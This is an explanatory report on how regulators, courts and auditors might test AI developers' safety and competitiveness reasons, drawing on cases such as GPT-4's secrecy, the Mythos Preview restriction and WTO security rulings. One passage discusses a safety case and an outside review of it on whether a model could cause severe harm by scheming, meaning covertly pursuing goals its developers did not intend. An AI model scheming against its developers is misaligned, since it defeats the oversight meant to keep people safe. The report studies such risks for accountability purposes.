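# Outside Review of AI Developers' Safety and Competitiveness Justifications

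## Decisions, reasons and the need for outside review

Developers, the companies that train AI models, often defend contested decisions by appealing to the public good. A safety justification claims that the developer made the decision in order to reduce harm from AI. A competitiveness justification claims that a country needs the decision to gain or keep a lead in AI. Either may be correct, but such reasons usually favour the company that gives them, and that company holds most of the evidence for them, so people outside it have cause to check. Outside review is a check of these reasons by a regulator, a court, an auditor or an independent researcher.

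An early and much-discussed case is OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam scores, benchmark results and an extensive account of risks, but few details about how the model was made. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer (the standard neural-network design for language models), trained on a mix of public and licensed data and refined using human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It explained the omission in half a sentence, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It also planned to share further details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

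In interviews that week, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* that, according to Sutskever, OpenAI mainly wanted to keep commercial rivals from copying its work quickly, and safety would become a reason to limit information later, as models grew more capable. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, he told The Verge's Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". This ranking does not appear in the technical report, which cites "both" reasons as if they were equal.

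Sutskever was referring to competition between companies. Developers also make a larger argument about competition between countries, and the two are easy to confuse because a company that wants to beat its rivals can describe that goal as a national interest.

The secrecy continued after GPT-4. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training computation were among the most opaque topics. Among the six companies included in all three editions of the index, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025. Part of the decline in scores may be due to substantial changes in the index's questions for 2025. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in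 2024 but not in 2025.

### The decisions that such reasons defend

Developers also defend decisions other than secrecy in this way, and what they ask the public to accept varies a good deal from one decision to another.

- Withholding or restricting a model, as Anthropic did on safety grounds with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Releasing a model despite known risks. Sutskever conceded to Kahn that GPT-4 was "flawed", but argued that its safeguards, OpenAI's terms of use and its monitoring of users made release appropriate.
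- Weakening a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, as Axios (2026) reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.
- Keeping information secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's size and training data.
- Seeking a law, opposing one, or asking for an exemption. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had for years stalled any broad regulation of the harms their products might do.

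In March 2023, OpenAI appealed to safety both when it declined to describe how its model was built, on the grounds that the model was too powerful, and when it sold access to the model, on the grounds that it was safe enough. These positions are compatible, because instructions for building a model carry different risks from supervised access to the finished product. But an appeal to safety can't settle whether to publish or withhold until someone specifies the harm, how it would occur, and what alternative it is being compared with.

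### What developers publish about their models

These disputes mostly concern frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It focuses on these systems partly because people understand new capabilities least.

A developer usually releases such a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's behaviour, the risks the developer looked for and the measures it took against them. The card for GPT-4 covered bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, among other risks, and described how experts in various fields had tried to make the model misbehave.

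A frontier safety framework is a standing company policy that covers severe risks across models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a framework typically sets out how the developer assesses risk, which levels of capability require stronger safeguards, when it would pause, and who inside the company decides. It is also supposed to justify the claim that these practices keep risk acceptable. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025.

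A risk report applies such a policy to the models a company has. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a risk report brings together what the models can do, how they might cause catastrophe and what safeguards are in place. It must also reflect Anthropic's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying a model justify the risks, so it is the natural place to look for a full safety justification. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

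### Why a developer's own account is not enough

Self-reporting matters more because outsiders mostly cannot check the reports against anything else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers keep much of what they know proprietary, and commercial considerations make it hard for them to share even their risk assessments. Policymakers may then have to act before they have clear evidence, which the report calls the "evidence dilemma".

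Publishing test results helps only a little. Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to disclose evaluations of capability and risk, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, and a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows the precise test conditions, or whether the company softened or held back bad results.

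A company judging whether its own model is too dangerous to release is also trying to release it ahead of rivals, so it gains from concluding that the model is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a developer's incentives can distort what the public hears. A developer might misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years while holding data on the harm their products caused, or it might avoid finding out. The tobacco comparison is an analogy about incentives and proves nothing about any AI company. The second danger seems more troubling because it requires no lie. A developer can report everything it knows and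 still leave the public badly informed, because it had little reason to look for unwelcome results. Even a developer that looks hard will miss problems, since people can use a general-purpose model in so many ways. Some evidence suggests that outsiders catch part of what developers miss. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

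Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, such as details of how a model might assist a chemical or biological attack. Much of the rest means little without expert interpretation. Together, these limits on what publication can achieve are the main argument for giving selected outsiders access to confidential material. But the outsiders may fail, as Enron's external auditors did when they failed to uncover its fraud. Anderljung and colleagues attribute that failure to the auditors' lack of independence from management, incentives not to criticise the company and formulaic standards, as well as too little expertise and too few resources among those overseeing the auditors. They warn that bad scrutiny can be worse than useless if it creates a false sense of security.

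Support for outside judgement comes from within the industry as well as from its critics. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. It recommends this for the whole industry.

### Accountability and the five parts of a review

Scholars of public administration studied what such an arrangement needs well before frontier models existed. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single person, such as a journalist.

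This definition excludes some things that people commonly call accountability. Openness alone does not qualify, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it. An explanation that the actor is free to withhold does not qualify either. The obligation can be informal, and an actor can even impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor has to feel bound by it. Consequences must also be possible, though they need not always follow. For Bovens, that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequence may be a fine or just public embarrassment, and it may come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose bad administration relies on parliament to act on the findings.

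Bovens was writing about European public institutions, which owe explanations because they exercise public authority. A private company's obligation to explain itself has to come from another source, such as a statute, a contract or a published promise, and much of the practical difficulty in reviewing AI developers comes from this.

With that adjustment, the definition gives a review five parts: a claim, evidence, a reviewer, a test and a consequence. The claim is the conduct and its justification, the evidence is the information the actor must supply, and the reviewer is the forum. The test is the standard that judgement requires. Bovens does not list it as a separate element, but he observes that different forums apply different criteria to the same conduct, so a review has to state which criteria it is using. The consequence is the same as in the original definition. The GPT-4 case had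 a claim but little of the other four parts.

| Part | What it settles | GPT-4 in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which decision the developer defends, and by what reason | Details of the model should stay secret because of competition and safety |
| Evidence | Which facts would support the reason, and who holds them | OpenAI held them and attached none to its stated reasons |
| Reviewer | Who may ask questions and expect answers | Unnamed third parties, at a later date, as advisers to OpenAI |
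| Test | The standard the reviewer applies | OpenAI named none |
| Consequence | What follows if the reason fails | Criticism in the press |

Journalists did act as an informal forum that week, but they had no power to compel answers. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that its training data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply.

### Whether a reason is sincere, true and sufficient

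Arguments about a developer's reasons often confuse three questions: whether the company is sincere, whether its reason is correct, and whether that reason, if correct, justifies the decision. A company's motive doesn't establish whether its claim is true or its decision is good, but people who distrust AI companies tend to infer that a claim is false because the motive is doubtful, and people who trust them tend to infer that a decision is good because the motive is honest.

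A company's stated reason is sincere if it actually influenced the decision. By Sutskever's account, safety influenced OpenAI less than competition did. Vincent also reports a suspicion that fear of lawsuits played a part, since text scraped from the web probably includes copyrighted work and several makers of AI image generators were already in court. Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the model's size. Public statements can seldom settle whether a reason was sincere. Internal records might, and so might conduct over time, since a company that withholds something for safety should keep withholding it even when that becomes expensive.

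Whether OpenAI's stated reason is true depends on the facts about harm, not on the company's motive. OpenAI had a better case than its critics tended to admit. Anderljung and colleagues, who argue against leaving such decisions to developers alone, accept that information about a model's size and training methods can make it easier for malicious actors to build a similar one. But Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail, and William Falcon of Lightning AI asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever granted that more people studying these models would be a good thing. Disclosure therefore has both safety risks and safety benefits. Secrecy is safer only if the risks are greater, and OpenAI's stated reason included no estimate of how the two compare.

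Sutskever also predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was on the wrong side of history about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). This is weaker evidence against the 2023 reasoning than it looks, because Altman spoke just after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shaken the industry. OpenAI's commercial position had changed, and his remark may reflect that more than any new finding about harm.

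When a true reason fails to justify a decision, it is most often because the reason is insufficient. The danger of publishing a training method does not by itself justify silence about where the training data came from. Nor does the danger of telling the public justify refusing to tell a regulator or an auditor in confidence, which OpenAI conceded by planning to show details to third parties. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but that individual companies should not be making such decisions. Tegmark's complaint to Axios is similar. He blames the companies for the race they now cite, since they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, a developer can truthfully say that its rivals will not wait and still have a poor excuse, because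 it helped create that situation.

A reviewer with access to the evidence can therefore answer the other two questions even without establishing the company's motives. The developer's sincerity matters most when outsiders lack that access, because they must then decide how far to trust its word.

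## Tests for a safety or competitiveness justification

Governments also defend harmful decisions by appealing to the public good, and constitutional and human rights courts have an established way to review those decisions, called the proportionality test. Under this test, a good aim can justify some harm, and judges examine whether it justifies the particular measure. The test suits AI developers' justifications because the aim (less harm, or a national lead) is rarely the weak part.

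### The proportionality test

A recent example is the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the British government froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman it did not accuse of any crime. The judges considered four questions.

- Legitimate aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? The government wanted to press Russia to end the war, and nobody disputed that aim.
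- Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to the aim? The majority accepted that each additional person under sanctions adds some pressure.
- Necessity: could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim just as well?
- Balance: does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the interests of the community? The freeze was drastic for Shvidler and disrupted his children's schooling, but the majority held that sanctions have to hurt if they are to work.

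The court upheld the freeze, with one judge dissenting.

For AI developers, necessity is often the hardest stage. It is where the option of confidential disclosure counts against OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4.

Judges can apply the test to the same facts and still disagree. In 2009 the British Treasury barred UK financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank, in order to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court overturned the ban by five votes to four. The majority thought it arbitrary to single out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. The minority saw good reasons for the choice and would have given the Treasury more latitude.

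Human rights law mainly binds states, so the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, applies the test to the company by relying on United Nations principles that companies should respect human rights. The Board's *Reasonable, Proportionate and Effective* (2025) recommends a similar test for large online platforms, which EU law requires to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against certain risks. After reading the platforms' risk assessments and the audits of them, the Board found that both companies and auditors struggled to explain why measures met this standard, and that auditors checked the steps a company had followed more than the substance of its analysis. Meta's definition of "proportionate" depends partly on whether its investment is in line with the risk, whereas a court mainly considers what other people lose.

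Shvidler had a right to his property, whereas a researcher or a small firm usually has no right to use an AI model. A reviewer of an AI developer can therefore borrow the test's structure but not its legal force. The reviewer should count burdens on users, researchers, rivals and the public even where no right is at stake.

### Further tests for an AI developer

A developer can profit from a decision that it defends on public grounds, so a review needs additional tests. Most of them appear in some form in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which sets guidelines for restricting a possible danger before the science is settled. It was written partly to stop governments from using safety as a disguise for protectionism, and critics suspect AI companies of something similar.

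The reviewer should compare the decision with what would otherwise happen. The Commission wants decision-makers to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term. This comparison is broader than the necessity stage because it includes what other people will do. Its result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "comparative" arguments, in which the reason for considering a system safe is that it is no worse than a baseline. Such an argument fails if the baseline is itself dangerous. A developer that uses its rivals' models as the baseline is arguing from marginal risk, the risk its model adds to theirs.

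A justification should also be consistent with the company's other statements and conduct. In the Bank Mellat case, ministers told Parliament that the problem lay in the bank's internal procedures, but in court the government relied on a risk common to all banking. The new reason made it harder to explain why other Iranian banks had not faced the same measures. In an earlier case, judges ruled against a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects but not British suspects who posed a similar threat. The government had to explain why ordinary policing was enough for the British suspects but not for the foreign ones. Reviewers can compare a developer's justification with what it tells investors, customers and regulators, and with how it treats its own similar models.

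Inconsistency doesn't always undermine a justification, though. Shvidler also complained that the government had left similar businessmen alone, and he lost. The UK Supreme Court explained that sparing them did not imply that a milder measure would have been enough. By the same reasoning, a developer that restricts one model but freely sells a similar one undermines its case only if it treats ordinary safeguards as adequate for the second and can't explain why they would fail for the first.

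A reviewer should also establish who bears the cost and who gains. This is part of the balance stage, but it deserves separate attention when the decision-maker may be among the winners. If the developer gains, it might have made the same decision without the stated reason, so the decision itself is poor evidence that the reason is sound. A costly decision is better evidence. (If rivals agree on a restriction together, competition law applies its own tests.)

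Finally, the developer should state in advance what would make it reverse the decision. Under the Commission's guidelines, a precautionary measure stays in place only while the science is incomplete or inconclusive and the risk remains unacceptably high. When it ends therefore depends on scientific progress, not on a set date. Someone must also be responsible for producing the missing evidence. Otherwise, a developer could restrict a model "until we understand the risks" and then never study them.

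When evidence is incomplete, the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. In most cases in Europe, consumers have to show that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, and authorities taking precautionary action may require a producer, case by case, to prove that there is no danger. A developer that gives a public reason for its decision has less cause to object to bearing the burden of proof, since it chose the reason and holds most of the evidence.

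### A worked example: 26 weeks of restricted access

A fictional developer has a new model that finds security flaws in software. The developer gives access to only 50 firms, for 26 weeks. It explains that the model has found 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and that the firms need time to fix them before attackers can use the model to find the same flaws. The firms fix 100 flaws a week.

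The aim is legitimate, and the restriction serves it if these 50 firms maintain the affected programs. But working through 1,000 flaws at 100 a week takes ten weeks, so the stated reason supports only the first ten weeks of the 26-week restriction.

This shows that the remaining weeks need another reason. The developer may have one, so this doesn't show that the developer is dishonest or that 26 weeks is too long.

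| Possible reason for weeks 11 to 26 | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|
| The model keeps finding new flaws | About 62 new flaws a week, so that the backlog shrinks by only about 38 |
| Users install the fixes slowly | Users need about 16 weeks after the last fix is ready |
| The remaining flaws are harder to fix | An average of about 38 repairs a week over the whole period |
| The 50 firms paid for a head start | A contract, which would explain the length without making it a safety measure |

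In the first row, if the model finds *n* new flaws a week, the firms clear the backlog in 1,000 / (100 − *n*) weeks. At 50 new flaws a week they need 20 weeks, and at 100 they never finish. A developer relying on this reason would therefore have to explain why it plans to stop at 26 weeks.

The other tests could shorten the period or change its terms. Suppose a rival will release an equally capable model after six weeks. By then the firms will have fixed 600 flaws, and attackers will be able to use the rival's model to look for the other 400. The restriction still has value for those six weeks, but much less afterwards. A less intrusive option may also exist, such as admitting more firms that maintain affected software, or releasing the model after ten weeks with its flaw-finding ability blocked. As for who loses and who gains, firms outside the 50 can't use the model to check their own code,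 while those inside get a head start. A sensible reversal condition would open access once the firms have fixed all 1,000 flaws, or after ten weeks unless the developer publishes figures that support an extension.

### Safety cases

A developer could present this reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One common format separates claims, arguments and evidence. In the example, the claim might be that restricting access for ten weeks prevents most attacks the model would otherwise make possible. The argument would be that attackers could not find these flaws without the model, and that the firms will fix them first. The evidence would include repair records and tests of whether existing tools find the same flaws. Separating these parts lets a reviewer accept the repair records and still reject the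 argument, perhaps because users have not installed the fixes.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other safety-critical industries adopted them later, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their frontier safety frameworks.

Google DeepMind published a safety justification for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, arguing that it could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The justification argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause such harm, and that test results suggested Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

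Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument with little input from the company. They praised its clarity but found serious gaps. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on the test tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

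The reviewers cited two accidents against the premise about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth, only a privileged position and a failure of ordinary controls. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so their argument rests mainly on the CrowdStrike case. That case is still a good counterexample, because one bad change that passes ordinary checks can be enough to cause severe harm.

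The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used this safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for deployment, which may be harsh if it was research. This uncertainty is a problem for outside review because a reviewer can't tell whether reasons are sufficient without knowing which decision they support. The reviewers also wanted the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it, particularly because it relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are deliberately improving.

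Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end of development, to argue that they tested the finished model and found nothing alarming. In other industries, engineers start the case early and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. A case written at the end risks being "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. A reviewer can partly guard against this by requesting records from before the decision and by building the opposing argument, as Barrett and colleagues did with three "counter-cases".

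### How far a state may judge its own security claims

Competitiveness justifications often involve national security, where governments claim that nobody else may judge their reasons. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel considered that claim in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting road and rail transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia invoked a security exception in the main treaty on trade in goods. The exception covers action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if taken during war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that this wording let it alone decide whether the exception applied, and the United States, as a third party, also argued that the panel could not review the matter.

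The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), was the first WTO report to discuss the exception, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. The panel rejected the argument that the exception was wholly "self-judging", and held that invoking it was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". It divided the question into several parts:

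- Whether an emergency exists is a matter of fact, which the panel decides for itself.
- A state may generally define its own essential security interests, but only in good faith. It may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests to escape its obligations.
- The state must describe those interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give.
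- The measure must be minimally plausible as a way to protect those interests.
- If it is, the state decides for itself whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won, although it had described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel found this barely sufficient, because the conflict with Ukraine was so close to war. It also accepted that Russia's 2016 restrictions were a direct response to Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union, but called this only part of the explanation. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the case, finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and questions whether they were plausible as security measures. The plausibility requirement is therefore easy to meet, even for a measure that also has commercial motives.

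For an AI company, good faith would rule out relabelling a wish to beat rivals as a national interest. The company would have to explain more than Russia had to, because a national lead in AI is much further from armed conflict than a border beside a war. It would have to specify which lead it means, over whom, and what its country would lose without it. Minimum plausibility would then require some link between the decision and that lead. Keeping a training method from foreign rivals might easily pass this test, but hiding safety incidents from a domestic regulator would need much more explanation.

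But the panel let Russia decide what was necessary only because the treaty refers to what a state "considers necessary". A company has no such treaty and does not have a state's responsibility for defence. A reviewer should therefore require at least good faith and plausibility from a company, and then apply the full proportionality test.

The ruling remains contested. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the US asks WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of the exception. Under this proposal, as *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) describes it, a panel would only note that a state had invoked security and would not review the claim. The US argues that litigating such claims is futile because no ruling will change a state's view of its essential security. In *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, Naidu (2026)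 warns that the change would create a "zone of immunity for industrial policy" that most developing countries could not use. The Biden administration proposed a similar interpretation in 2024 but emphasised that states harmed by a security measure could still seek a rebalancing of trade terms. That idea could be useful for AI companies too, since a reviewer could still consider whether a developer that can't reveal its reasons should compensate those harmed.

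### Expertise, hindsight and the depth of review

Developers can reasonably object that outsiders understand the models less well than they do, and will use hindsight to judge a decision made under uncertainty. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives the first objection some support. Some of the six reviewers had never worked on safety cases before, and the group had to guess how widely the company used the model internally.

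Courts face the same objection from governments, and they respond by varying how closely they review each question. In Shvidler's case, the UK Supreme Court gave ministers wide latitude on whether sanctions would help to restrain Russia, because the government has experts and secret information that judges lack. It did not credit ministers with any such advantage in assessing the effect on Shvidler and his family. The same distinction works for a developer, whose engineers probably know best whether a model can find serious flaws but have no special knowledge of how the restriction harms the firms left out.

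The court also deferred because ministers answer to the public for national security. Companies don't, so they can ask for latitude on technical questions but have a weaker claim to it on the final balance. Some judges would not defer on that balance even to a government. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decides on the Correct Standard of Review for Proportionality* reports that Lord Leggatt, dissenting in Shvidler's case, wrote that judges "are abdicating their responsibility" if they defer to the executive's view of it. The European Commission calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility".

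The complaint about hindsight is fair when a reviewer is judging whether a past decision was reasonable. The reviewer should then use the evidence that the developer had, or should have gathered, at the time. But many of these decisions continue for months, and reviewers should use current evidence to judge whether a restriction should stay in place. The British judges assessed the sanctions as they stood at the hearing, and accepted updated reasons because ministers had kept the measures under review. Reasons that first appear after a challenge may need closer scrutiny, though they can still deserve respect if they are given in good faith and within the decision-maker's expertise. A reversal condition also helps guard against hindsight, because it commits both sides to a standard before anyone knows the outcome.

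Reviews should go deeper when the stakes are higher. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers estimate the stakes themselves, based on the severity of the possible harm, how widely people are exposed to it, and how well anyone could control it. For a minor decision, checking that the reason is plausible and consistent may be enough. If the decision could lead to many deaths, reviewers need to see confidential evidence and analyse for themselves how the harm might happen.

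A thorough review takes time, however. Their own took about four person-months over three months, and a review of that length would outlast the ten weeks that the stated reason supports in the fictional example. A quick check at the start would be more useful there. Dividing 1,000 by 100 takes no security expertise, and the developer could then use the ten weeks to produce its evidence for the other 16 weeks.

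## Withholding or restricting a model for safety

OpenAI was the first prominent developer to hold back a language model on safety grounds. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write fairly coherent text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two young computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy, which took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train.

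OpenAI used the nine months to have outside researchers study the model. They found that readers often thought its text credible, and that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or the model may not have been good enough to be worth misusing, so the lack of strong evidence doesn't quite support critics' conclusion that the fear had been exaggerated. The copy from Brown shows more clearly that withholding a model only delays access to its capabilities.

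### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it wanted defenders to use the time to repair important software. It expected other developers to have similar models before long. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, describes a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

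Anthropic therefore gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. This is the kind of reversal condition a reviewer should look for, although Anthropic did not specify how well the safeguards had to work.

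Two details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model matter for outside review. A footnote says that the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic did so at its own discretion, so a reviewer has no standard set in advance for judging the decision, and Anthropic could end the restriction just as freely. The *System Card* also reports that Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

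On 2 June 2026, Anthropic widened access by adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the general public. In October, it opened a programme with three levels of access, and any security team can apply.

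### What outside tests found

The safety justification depends on whether the model had these abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute ran the most direct outside test, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

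Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attack needs many in sequence, so the institute had also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents a network that controls industrial equipment.

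These conditions were easier than real ones. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview, once it had access, could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

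In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported the institute's second test, in which a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Shah took the results to mean that the model had gained new abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that partners had received the stronger version on 7 April, while some early tests used a weaker internal one. If so, the institute's first results understated the abilities that Anthropic was restricting.

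Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined the results of about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it finds them.

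The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools.

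If attackers could already find flaws with older models, withholding Mythos Preview mainly denied them a better way of turning those flaws into working attacks. This benefit is narrower than the headline about thousands of flaws suggests, but it is the part of Anthropic's claim with the best outside support.

### Computing cost, publicity and favoured partners

Even if a model is dangerous, its developer may have withheld or restricted it for another reason. Critics and competitors have offered three other explanations, and each predicts something that the safety explanation does not.

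| Main reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety | The restriction follows the dangerous abilities, and continues for them even when the model is cheap to run |
| Computing cost | Access widens as costs fall or capacity grows, whatever the state of the safeguards |
| Publicity | Outside tests find much less than the company announced |
| Advantage for chosen partners | Partners can use the model for general business, and access depends on ties to the developer |

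Anthropic's own draft announcement supports the cost explanation. The company accidentally left the draft in a public data store in March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. The Decoder quotes another passage, in which Anthropic planned to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The finished announcement instead makes general release depend on safeguards.

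OpenAI also told investors that a shortage of computing power explained the delay, according to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, though as a rival it had an interest in saying so. In the spring the White House cited both security and computing capacity in opposing a plan to admit about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that officials including David Sacks, an adviser on AI, believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But it was answering a question about admitting more companies, and it could have had enough capacity for 120 organisations and far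 too little for the public.

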